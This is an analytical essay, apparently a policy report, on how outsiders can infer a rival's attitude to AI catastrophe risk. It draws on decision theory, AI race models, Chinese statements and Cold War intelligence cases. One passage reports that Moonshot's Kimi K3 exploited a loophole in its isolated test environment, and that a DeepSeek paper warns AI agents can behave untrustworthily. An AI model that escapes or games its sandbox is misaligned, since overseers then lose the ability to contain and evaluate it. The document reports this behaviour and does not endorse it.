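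The inference only works if the $1,000 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. Suppose a farmer doesn't mind whether she gets $1,000 if there is a drought or $1,000 if there isn't. She may think a drought is 50% likely, or she may think it is one-third likely and need the money twice as badly when her crops fail. The two bets would be equally good for her in the second case too, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. More bets of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

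Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short general proof. Suppose a person's choices fit the probabilities p(s) for each possible state of the world s, along with values u for the outcomes. Take any other set of probabilities r(s), none of them zero. Then

p(s) × u = r(s) × [p(s) ÷ r(s) × u].

A second person with probabilities r(s), whose values in each state are the first person's multiplied by p(s) ÷ r(s), will therefore make exactly the same choices. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, likewise found that the probabilities in Savage's framework are not unique once the value of an outcome depends on the event. Savage's method gets a single set of probabilities by assuming that the value doesn't depend on the event. Karni later called that assumption a convention and pointed out that no choice could confirm it.

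A catastrophe is an extreme case of such dependence, since nobody can enjoy the winnings from a bet that humanity would perish.

The reckless and unconvinced actors are nearly a pair of the kind Baccelli describes. The reckless actor thinks catastrophe is 20 times as likely as the unconvinced actor does, but considers it only a twentieth as bad, so p × L is 5 for both. The match would be exact if pausing carried no loss and the unconvinced actor valued the prize at about 9.05 instead of 10. If an analyst offered both actors smaller and smaller prizes, they would stop racing at about the same point.

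According to Baccelli, theorists commonly hold that a person's choices can reveal their beliefs about an event only if they can influence it. Baccelli thinks that condition may be sufficient but isn't necessary. AI developers can take precautions that give them some influence over whether a catastrophe happens, so their spending on precautions might seem to reveal what they believe about the risk.

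The amount a developer would spend on a precaution would help reveal its attitude to risk only if analysts knew what the developer thought the precaution would achieve. In the example, lowering the risk is worth the reduction in p multiplied by G + L. A precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 1 to the unconvinced actor and only 0.06 to the reckless one, so the amount each would spend on it would easily distinguish them. But a precaution that halves the risk, whatever the risk is, is worth about 2.5 to the unconvinced actor and 3 to the reckless one, so they would spend almost the same on it.

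Hypothetical questions can also help separate a person's probabilities from their values. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) combines preferences among real options with preferences among imaginary lotteries, and under certain conditions the two together yield both the probabilities and the values. A psychologist can put such questions to a volunteer, but a government questioned by foreign analysts can give false answers without penalty.

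### Models that start from known attitudes

People who build mathematical models of AI races mostly assume what each side wants and believes and then calculate how it will behave, rather than inferring its wants and beliefs from its behavior.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model, describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much they mind losing. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

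When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each settles on

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or on complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1 give a safety level of 0.5, but so do e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. An outsider who saw only the precautions couldn't tell whether the teams were bitter enemies or whether cutting corners simply gave them a bigger advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a single value of e for every team. They also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, which is arguably the most reckless attitude possible. They do vary how much the teams know about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster under their formulas is 50% if nobody knows anything and 67% if everyone knows everything, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer safety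 precautions. Better information about capabilities, which is easier to get than information about attitudes to risk, can therefore make a race more dangerous.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses or races, and if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The model has four "strategic worlds":

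- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause.
- *Preemption*: both states race.
- *Trust*: each state would pause if the other did, but will race if the other races.
- *Subversion*: the state in front pauses and the state behind races.

Their formulas show how little a race reveals about the racers' attitudes to risk. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the better-placed side usually wins (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation). Both are certain to race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. The range in between is Trust. There, two states may each race because the other is racing, even if both think losing control would be eight times as bad as victory would be good. An outsider who saw them race would learn only that C was below about 8.9.

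Now suppose one state has a lead, so that it would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, and C is 2 for both. The leader does better by pausing and the state behind does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both have the same beliefs and values, yet a commentator in the leading country could easily conclude that only the other side was reckless.

The two models take most of what an analyst would want to find out as given:

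| | Armstrong and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1 − s for the winner, known to all | 15% if the winner raced, otherwise 0 |
| Badness of catastrophe | The same for every team | C, the same for both states |
| Badness of losing | e, the same for every team | W, the same for both states |
| What can be uncertain | Capabilities | Which state wins |

Neither model pairs a convinced actor with an unconvinced one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this gap, describe C as an "exogenous objective variable" and leave differing beliefs to later research. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, but their evidence is mostly open letters, polls of Americans and steps by Western governments, which is weak evidence of Beijing's view. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for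 a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The fearful actor behaves like a state in the Trust world. It doesn't fit the *prisoner's dilemma*, the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the case for racing before they argue against it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other stops. An American who assumes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma has therefore already assumed that China isn't fearful.

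### Huawei's explanation

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay came out, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, gave reporters in Shanghai a reason for Chinese developers to speed up. He said that American developers might perceive a type of risk that Chinese ones could not. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* quotes him as saying that Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" until they, too, ran into the dangers. He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

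Huawei published its own account of the session on October 5. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, Xu added in that account that people in the Chinese market may feel AI risk less than Americans do, and that Chinese developers might feel the same way as Americans once they reach the same level.

At face value, Xu is describing an unconvinced actor, whose p is low because it hasn't yet run into the danger. His explanation implies that Chinese developers will worry more as their models improve. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, as most of the estimates in the previous section suggest, they should match the American models of mid-2026 by about spring 2027. If their developers then run into the same problems and carry on at the same speed, Xu's explanation will no longer account for their behavior.

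Xu would have reason to say this even if he didn't believe it. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced AI, so it profits when Chinese developers speed up. (On the same day he said that Huawei couldn't make enough equipment to meet domestic demand.)

Moving towards a danger to learn about it makes sense if the early accidents are small, because developers can study them and change course, but not if the first convincing evidence is a catastrophe.

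Some Chinese developers evidently see some of the risks already. Thorbecke notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that AI agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way. The American firm Frontier Security says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment. But Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that an Oxford researcher agrees with Xu's premise. Both accounts could be right, because a developer can see an agent misbehave without concluding that a much stronger one might cause a catastrophe.

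Other people in China have objected to a slowdown for a different reason. Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media share the suspicion Leia Wang described in Beijing, and argue that a slowdown could preserve the American lead. That is a worry about q and D in the model. So within days of Amodei's essay, people in China had given one reason that fits the unconvinced actor and another that fits the fearful one.

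### Whose attitude?

Xu speaks for Huawei, and Huawei doesn't decide how much risk China will accept. Someone who says "China is reckless" could mean the Communist Party's leadership, a ministry or a laboratory, and the evidence about each is different.

Analysts judge how China's leaders view AI risk partly from their choice of words. In his speech at the World AI Conference, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* suggests that the phrase could show growing worry about AI systems behaving unpredictably. But an essay published the day before in the Party's top theory journal treats human control as partly a matter of preserving human judgment and power, whereas Western debates concentrate on extinction or takeover by superintelligence. "Human control" may therefore refer to a different fear in China than in the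 West.

Official documents and company plans also make a country's attitude to risk harder to judge. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, describes AI as having a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance over whether it could escape human control. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had earlier announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used Wu's plan to illustrate what the United States would face if it stopped alone. The institute was thus treating one company's ambition as a sign of China's willingness to continue.

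Even a single committee may have no attitude in the sense that a person has one. Suppose three officials vote on two questions:

| Official | Is the risk of catastrophe large? | Should we race? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Cautious |
| B | No | Yes | Unconvinced |
| C | Yes | Yes, because the rival will | Fearful |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Looks reckless |

The minutes would show that the committee thought the risk was large and voted to race anyway, even though none of its members was reckless. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. An archive containing only the committee's decisions could therefore mislead a historian, who would need each member's reasons to correct the mistake.

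Any one laboratory may be able to act without the agreement of the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious actor may then determine the outcome. If each of ten Chinese laboratories independently had a 10% chance of being reckless, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. An American who found a reckless one would have learned something important about the danger, but very little about Chinese laboratories in general. The same calculation applies to laboratories in the United States.

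If Beijing can halt any Chinese laboratory, the leadership's attitude to risk matters most, but if it can't, the attitude of the least cautious laboratory does. The claim that Beijing has this power is closer to a claim about capability, and outsiders can look for cases in which Beijing has used it.

People can defend a claim about China's attitude to AI risk against almost any evidence if they don't specify whose attitude they mean. If Xi warns about losing control, someone convinced of Chinese recklessness can reply that the laboratories will race regardless. If a laboratory delays a release, they can reply that the Party will order it to hurry. Someone convinced of Chinese caution can likewise dismiss a careless laboratory by saying the Party would step in, and a careless official by saying the engineers know better. A claim about a specific actor and action, such as "DeepSeek will not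 delay a model after a serious incident", is much easier to test.

### Does only conduct matter for policy?

For some policies, a rival's attitude to risk doesn't matter. A defense planner might point out that if China builds a dangerous system, Americans face the same danger whatever the builder was thinking. Export controls limit the chips a developer can get, and to the extent that they work, they work on reckless, unconvinced and fearful developers alike. Defenses against cyberattacks don't depend on the attacker's beliefs either.

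But many policies are meant to change what a rival chooses to do, and the three actors respond differently to these policies, as they did to the pause and to persuasion. Reassurance about how the winner would behave could also stop the fearful actor. If it halved D to 10, pausing while the rival kept racing would be worth −9 to this actor, compared with the −10.5 it expects from racing, so it would pause. The reckless actor is much harder to stop. Even if its rival pauses, it keeps racing unless the prize falls from 10 to below about 5.6.

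Racing harder makes matters worse if the rival is fearful. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the model's terms, such officials have a very large D, and every sign that the other side is speeding up gives them more reason to keep racing.

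If Washington mistakes a fearful government for a reckless one, it will reject a mutual pause that both sides would have preferred. It may instead pause alone and lose its lead if it mistakes a reckless or unconvinced government for a fearful one. Washington should therefore decide how strictly to verify a pause, and how much of its lead it can risk on one, based on how likely it thinks the rival is to be fearful, reckless or unconvinced.

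American policy can also change the Chinese conduct that Americans are trying to interpret. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the belief that a race is under way takes hold. If a fearful Chinese government saw the United States accelerate, it would raise its estimate of q and accelerate too. Washington would then see the racing it had predicted, even if China would have stopped had the United States stopped.

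## Two Cold War claims about the Soviet Union and when each was corrected

For more than forty years, Americans made claims about what the Soviet Union could do and what it would risk. As the country fell apart, researchers began to interview some of the people whose thinking American analysts had been guessing at. Nobody can yet do this with China's leaders. Two of the claims are documented well enough to compare. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have a large force of long-range missiles, and analysts used satellite photographs to correct the forecast by September 1961. In 1976, a group of outside experts known as Team B told the CIA that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The best evidence against that claim comes from interviews in the 1990s, and the claim still has defenders.

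### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. American analysts had photographs of only parts of the country, so they worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build and guessed how many Soviet leaders would want. In August 1958 they concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962.

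Politicians and journalists often turned claims about what the Soviet Union could build into claims about what it would build. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet ICBMs by 1961. Senators Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy used the charge in his 1960 campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

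By 1960 the official forecasts were lower, but the agencies disagreed widely. In May 1961, a CIA official listed the competing figures in the agency's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

| Forecast or count of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
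| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later counts | 4 at the one operational base | Roughly 100 |

In August 1960 an American Corona spy satellite returned film of Soviet territory for the first time. Government censors blacked out the source of the new evidence in the joint estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) before the U.S. Department of State published it, but historians know that much of the evidence came from Corona satellites.

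Analysts first studied the Soviet test ranges and then looked for similar layouts elsewhere. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They identified five confirmed or possible bases, two of them in places they hadn't suspected, and found none at many of the places they had. Not all of the new evidence was reassuring, since it also supported the existing estimate of 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

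Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organization close to the Air Force. He later recalled that the estimate gave the Soviet Union exactly four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, repeats his figure. The analysts actually wrote 10–25 launchers, to allow for some they might have missed. The CIA's 1960 forecast of 150 was at least six times too high by either count.

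In October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told the public that the United States was well ahead. The 1958 estimate had taken about three years to correct, and the 1960 forecasts less than two. The correction came too late to inform Americans who voted in November 1960.

The analysts' forecast of Soviet capability was wrong partly because it relied on a guess about Soviet plans. In a document published by the U.S. Department of State, they explained that they had assumed a fairly steady programme to deploy the first type of ICBM. By September they believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. A forecast of capability can therefore fail because analysts misjudge a rival's intentions, even when they understand its factories well.

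### Why a lower count left the Soviet threat intact

In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg writes that officials accepted the new number without revising their view of what Soviet leaders wanted. He and his colleagues had believed the Soviet government was bent on world domination and racing to acquire the means for a surprise attack. Yet it passed up a chance to get far ahead of the United States between 1958 and 1961. Ellsberg thought this should have made people doubt their whole view of Soviet aims.

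The September estimate supports his account of how officials reacted. It gave a lower number of launchers but kept the judgment that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable.

They were right about that. By October 1972 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 in the United States. The small force of 1961 was good evidence against a crash programme for a surprise attack but weak evidence about long-term aims, because an ambitious government might also have waited for a better missile.

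The political scientist Ole Holsti published a study in 1962 that helps to explain how a view of a rival can survive friendly behavior. He collected 434 public documents in which John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, discussed the Soviet Union between 1953 and 1959. From these he extracted more than 3,500 statements of judgment and scored them on four scales:

- whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile
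- whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak
- whether its policies were succeeding or failing
- whether it was good or bad overall

Holsti then calculated how closely the scores moved together over time. A correlation of 1 means two scores rose and fell in perfect step, and a correlation near 0 means they had no straight-line relationship. In six-month periods when Dulles saw less Soviet hostility, he also tended to see less Soviet strength and success, with correlations of roughly 0.7. His overall judgment of the Soviet Union had almost no correlation with the hostility he perceived.

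Holsti concluded that Dulles attributed friendlier Soviet behavior to weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles put the decision down to economic need and suggested that the men might be put to work on nuclear weapons. Explained this way, a troop cut couldn't count in Moscow's favor, though an increase would have counted against it.

The study covers one man's public statements, and a secretary of state may say things he doesn't fully believe in order to hold an alliance together. It also can't show that Dulles was wrong, because the Soviet economy was short of labour and a hostile government under strain would have made the same cut.

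In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis defended part of this way of thinking. He argued that everyone, including scientists, interprets new evidence using existing beliefs. Someone who abandoned a well-supported theory after each awkward result would learn very little. The mistake is to use a belief to explain an ambiguous event and then count the event as more support for the belief. An analyst who is 80% sure that a rival is hostile should still be 80% sure after seeing three events that a friendly rival would have been just as likely to cause. If the analyst instead treats each event as twice as likely if the rival is hostile, that confidence rises to 97%.

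### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the secret evidence behind the government's annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team that studied Soviet aims. According to the team's own report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the organizers deliberately chose people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had. They gave the team twelve weeks to consider whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied.

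Team B concluded that Soviet leaders seemed to believe "nuclear war could be fought and won". In the simple model of risk attitude, this is mainly a claim that the leaders considered the loss, L, bearable. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B accused the official analysts of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did.

Team B also argued that hardware evidence from satellites and listening stations could show analysts what the Soviet Union had built, but not why. Analysts still had to assume some purpose to make sense of the weapons, and if they didn't state their assumption, they would probably fall back on their own values. Team B cited a 1964 estimate that there was no reason to believe the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in ICBMs, though within a decade the Soviet Union had far more ICBMs than the United States.

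This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the missile gap, where analysts had relied on an assumption about Soviet plans. But Team B's remedy was to give more weight to "soft" evidence, such as military doctrine and leaders' statements. Outsiders can read a general's article about victory as a sincere belief or as an attempt to keep up morale, and satellite images can't show which reading is right. American officials also talked about winning, and a Soviet Team B could have used their statements as the same kind of evidence. The essay *Team B*, written ten years after the exercise, cites an official who said that anyone in his position who didn't prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved to be impeached.

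Team B attributed Soviet caution mostly to Soviet leaders' realistic judgment that their country was still too weak, and expected them to take more risks as the balance shifted in their favour. Dulles had reasoned similarly, but Team B at least suggested a date, warning that a threat might peak in about 1980 to 1983. Those years passed without a Soviet attack on the United States or its NATO allies. A defender of Team B could reply that American rearmament had deterred one, and critics couldn't point to a failed prediction because the team hadn't said what Soviet leaders would do at the peak.

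The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* says that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but that its members represented only one segment of opinion and spent too much effort attacking old estimates.

### A missing detector and 500 bombers

American submarines carrying nuclear missiles were a serious obstacle to any Soviet hope of winning a nuclear war, because they could hide at sea and retaliate. Official analysts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to learn to find and track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B considered this far too confident. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on methods that didn't rely on sound, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic field, and American analysts knew little about the results.

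Team B then wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

Failing to find a system can't by itself make its existence more likely. Suppose analysts would find no trace of a working system 60% of the time if it existed, and would always find no trace if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, and someone who started at 30% should drop to about 20%. If the Soviet Union could hide the system perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%. Heavy spending could justify starting at a higher probability, but the missing system would still be no reason to raise it. (Officials made a similar mistake about Iraq's missing weapons before 2003.)

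Team B asked for a neutral scientific review, and it was certain only that the chance of Soviet success wasn't zero. Some Soviet submarines carried wake sensors, but nothing that came out after the Cold War suggests that the Soviet navy could reliably find American missile submarines across the open ocean.

The team's forecast for the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was easier to check. The Soviet air force had just over 20 in service in 1976, and the team expected perhaps 500 to have been built by early 1984. That would have required the Soviet Union to build more than 60 a year. It built about 30 a year, and the historian Anne Cahn later put the 1984 total at 235. Total production did not approach 500 until the 1990s.

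Team B had used the forecast to support a claim about Soviet intentions. Its members conceded that the Backfire's bases, short missions and lack of tanker aircraft suggested it was meant for targets in Europe and China. But they argued that 500 Backfires, together with another new bomber, would be too many for those targets alone, so the Soviet Union might intend some of them for use against the United States. This argument was much weaker with half as many Backfires. Counting aircraft could therefore undermine one reason for the claim without settling whether it was true.

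### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Starting in 1990, John Hines, who had worked on Soviet military strategy for the US government, interviewed General Staff officers, missile designers, military analysts and Communist Party officials who had helped to plan that strategy. He compared their accounts with American estimates made while the strategy was being planned, including Team B's. He and two colleagues, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull, wrote up the results for the Pentagon in 1995. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines's doctoral thesis (1995), presents much of the same evidence.

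Hines tried to ask everyone the same questions, to interview people separately, and to avoid telling one witness what another had said. Many witnesses distrusted him at first and preferred to meet foreigners in groups. He interviewed most of them more than once, some over three or four years.

The interviews contradict Team B's main claim. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet institute for missile research, said his staff gave the defense minister calculations in 1968 showing that the Soviet Union couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. General Andrian Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button to launch a simulated counterattack. Danilevich said Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked whether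 this was definitely an exercise.

Other parts of the interviews support Team B:

| Team B's claim | What the interviewees said |
|---|---|
| Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war | Informed officers didn't, but official ideology required them to say it was possible |
| They sought superiority over the United States | Yes, mainly because they thought it would make them safer |
| They would strike first if an attack seemed imminent | Military planners long preferred this, though they doubted it would work |
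| They saw no conflict between deterring a war and preparing to fight one | Yes |

Team B was partly right even about the claim in the first row. Danilevich said that officials suppressed the most frightening studies, or changed the assumptions to make the results less bleak, and that the view that survival was possible remained accepted until the early 1980s. Team B had therefore found a real official belief, but wrongly assumed that the people in charge shared it. Hines thinks American analysts relied too much on the views of one influential faction, which included Andrei Grechko, the defense minister until 1976, but didn't ultimately control decisions.

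The third row is also evidence against some of Team B's opponents. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) points out that American officials came to play down the chance of a Soviet first strike in a crisis. This reassuring mistake could have led them to take steps that provoked such a strike.

Hines found that weapons were poor evidence of Soviet plans, because factory managers and weapons designers often had more influence than the generals over what the Soviet Union built. One factory director asked the defense minister to buy a few dozen more missiles. When the minister asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" and the minister bought them. At one point the Soviet Union had up to twelve types of ICBM in service because no leader wanted to disappoint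 a design bureau. Jervis had warned in general terms that governments tend to see a rival's behavior as more centralized and planned than it is.

Soviet officials made similar inferences about the United States. Almost all the interviewees said they had thought the Americans were preparing to strike first. One of their reasons, according to Burr and Savranskaya, was that American missile silos stood close together and had relatively little protection, so the missiles seemed useful only to a country that meant to fire before an attack arrived. Their fear had some basis, because American war plans included an option to strike first if an attack appeared imminent.

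Hines also describes how people who portrayed Soviet leaders as reckless warmongers used his work from the 1980s, though he rejected their view. Many American officials believed that Soviet generals would use nuclear weapons almost casually. To counter this, Hines stressed how hard the generals were preparing to fight a war in Europe without them. Some officials took this to mean that the Soviet Union was planning to start such a war.

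### How far to trust the interviews

The interviewees had reasons to make themselves look good. Retired officers could gain sympathy by saying they had dreaded nuclear war and blame the arms build-up on the factories. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't entirely convinced by the evidence about the factories. Brezhnev and Grechko had died before Hines began, so he relied on their subordinates. Danilevich's interviews fill about a third of the published record, and he is the source of the account of Brezhnev's trembling hand.

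Witnesses also disagreed about facts that should have been easier to remember than attitudes. Two said the Soviet Union had deployed "Dead Hand", a system that would automatically order a nuclear counterattack if the leadership were killed. Two others, including one who said he had helped design it, said it never went into service with an automatic trigger.

Hines repeatedly tried and failed to get access to Soviet documents from after 1963. He argued, correctly, that documents rarely record why officials made a decision, but minutes from the time would have shown whether the fears his witnesses described already existed in the 1970s. Some independent evidence supports the witnesses' accounts. Hines compared the interviews with Soviet military lectures from 1973 to 1975, which a foreign student had copied out and later given to the United States, and found the same lack of confidence in winning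 a nuclear war.

Some American strategists remain unpersuaded. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites Pipes for the view that Soviet leaders built up their forces so they could fight and win a war if deterrence failed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) recommends Team B's criticisms as a guide to current rivals. Trachtenberg's version is easier to defend than the original, because a government can want the ability to win without believing it has that ability.

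### When the reassuring view was wrong

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. It soon set up a large secret programme to develop such weapons, partly inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

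American intelligence suspected a weapons accident. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a prominent campaigner against biological weapons, examined the evidence, questioned Soviet doctors and found the official explanation plausible. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led an investigation in Sverdlovsk, which showed in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

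People who trusted the treaty had been wrong about a capability for about 17 years, longer than it took Hines to begin checking Team B's main claim. They had also been wrong about what Soviet leaders would risk, since those leaders had broken the treaty and allowed anthrax production in a city of more than a million people. Soviet scientists had misjudged the United States too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed the Americans were secretly running their own programme until he toured their abandoned facilities in December 1991.

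In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, checked the forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces that American defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s. Compared with what the Soviet Union later deployed, the forecasts were usually too low, and often even the top of the range fell short. American analysts had overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, then underestimated it for most of the following decade.

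The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* agrees that analysts in the 1960s tended to underestimate Soviet forces, and says this was because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. Missile counts exposed the mistake within a few years. Claims about how much a rival will spend are easier to check than claims about how much danger it will accept, because missiles cost money even if no one uses them.

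Wohlstetter's evidence also bears on whether the Soviet Union was acting out of fear and would stop building if the United States did. The United States stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." The paper presents this as a warning against expecting China to respond to American restraint.

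This was a poor test of whether the Soviet Union was a fearful actor, because the United States hadn't really paused. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads each and making them more accurate, and Soviet officials told Hines that these improvements had alarmed them. The continued Soviet build-up doesn't show that Soviet leaders were reckless either. Costlow and colleagues themselves accept Hines's finding that Soviet factories were its main cause, and a factory manager worried about jobs would have kept asking for orders whatever the Americans did.

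### Comparing the delays

| Claim | Made | Main check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union will have 150 ICBMs in mid-1961 | 1960 | Satellite photographs, 1961 | Under 2 years |
| It will have built perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 | 1976 | Aircraft counts, 1984 | About 7 years |
| Its leaders think they can win a nuclear war | 1976 | Interviews, 1990–1995 | 14–19 years |
| It has given up biological weapons | 1972 | Defector, 1989; admission, 1992 | 17–20 years |

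The missile gap and Team B's main claim fit the view that claims about attitude take longer to correct, but they are too different to prove it. They come from different decades, and each correction depended on an event that had little to do with the claim. Belief in the missile gap could have lasted until the mid-1960s if the Corona satellites had arrived five years later, and if the Soviet Union had survived, Hines might never have got his interviews.

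The second and third rows make a better comparison because Team B made both claims about the Soviet Union in the same report. The bomber forecast was testable sooner mainly because Team B gave a number and a date. Nobody could have fully tested it before 1984, so the seven-year delay partly reflects the date the team chose. The claim about winning a nuclear war had no date, and Soviet leaders never faced the choice that would have tested it most directly.

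The last row shows that secrecy can delay the correction of a capability claim for just as long. Satellites could photograph missile bases, but they couldn't show whether a laboratory was making vaccines or weapons. The dispute over what had happened at Sverdlovsk largely ended once Yeltsin admitted the truth and Meselson's team published its map of the victims, whereas the argument over Team B continued after Hines's interviews.

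The table also leaves out claims that nobody has managed to check. If more of those are about attitude than capability, the table makes the difference in delay look smaller than it is. Soviet records from the 1970s could still overturn the correction of Team B's claim by showing that Brezhnev's advisers were more confident at the time than they later told Hines.

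## How claims that are hard to test help interested advocates

Americans waited at least 14 years for good evidence on Team B's claim that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, and Congress passed more than a dozen defense budgets in the meantime. An advocate who wants a budget, a contract or a law needs people to believe a claim only until they have acted on it, so a test that comes later can do the advocate as little harm as no test. Economists have found that when a speaker gains by being believed, how much a listener can learn depends heavily on whether the listener can check the evidence.

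### Silence and opponents

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom described a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it or keep quiet. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average goods, worth 3, every seller with a 4 or a 5 would publish the proof. The remaining silent sellers would have goods worth 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would publish too. Sellers with a 2 would then publish for the same reason. Only the worst sellers would stay silent, so buyers who understand this treat missing evidence as bad news.

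The same reasoning works for claims about AI capability. DeepSeek left a public hacking test out of its results for V4 Pro. A suspicious reader could have guessed that the model did relatively badly on it, as CAISI later found.

Many listeners aren't that suspicious. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even a naive listener can reach the right decision if the speakers have sufficiently opposed interests, because one side has a reason to publish whatever the other leaves out. This works only if someone on the other side hears the claim, knows the missing facts and can prove them.

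### When nobody can prove anything

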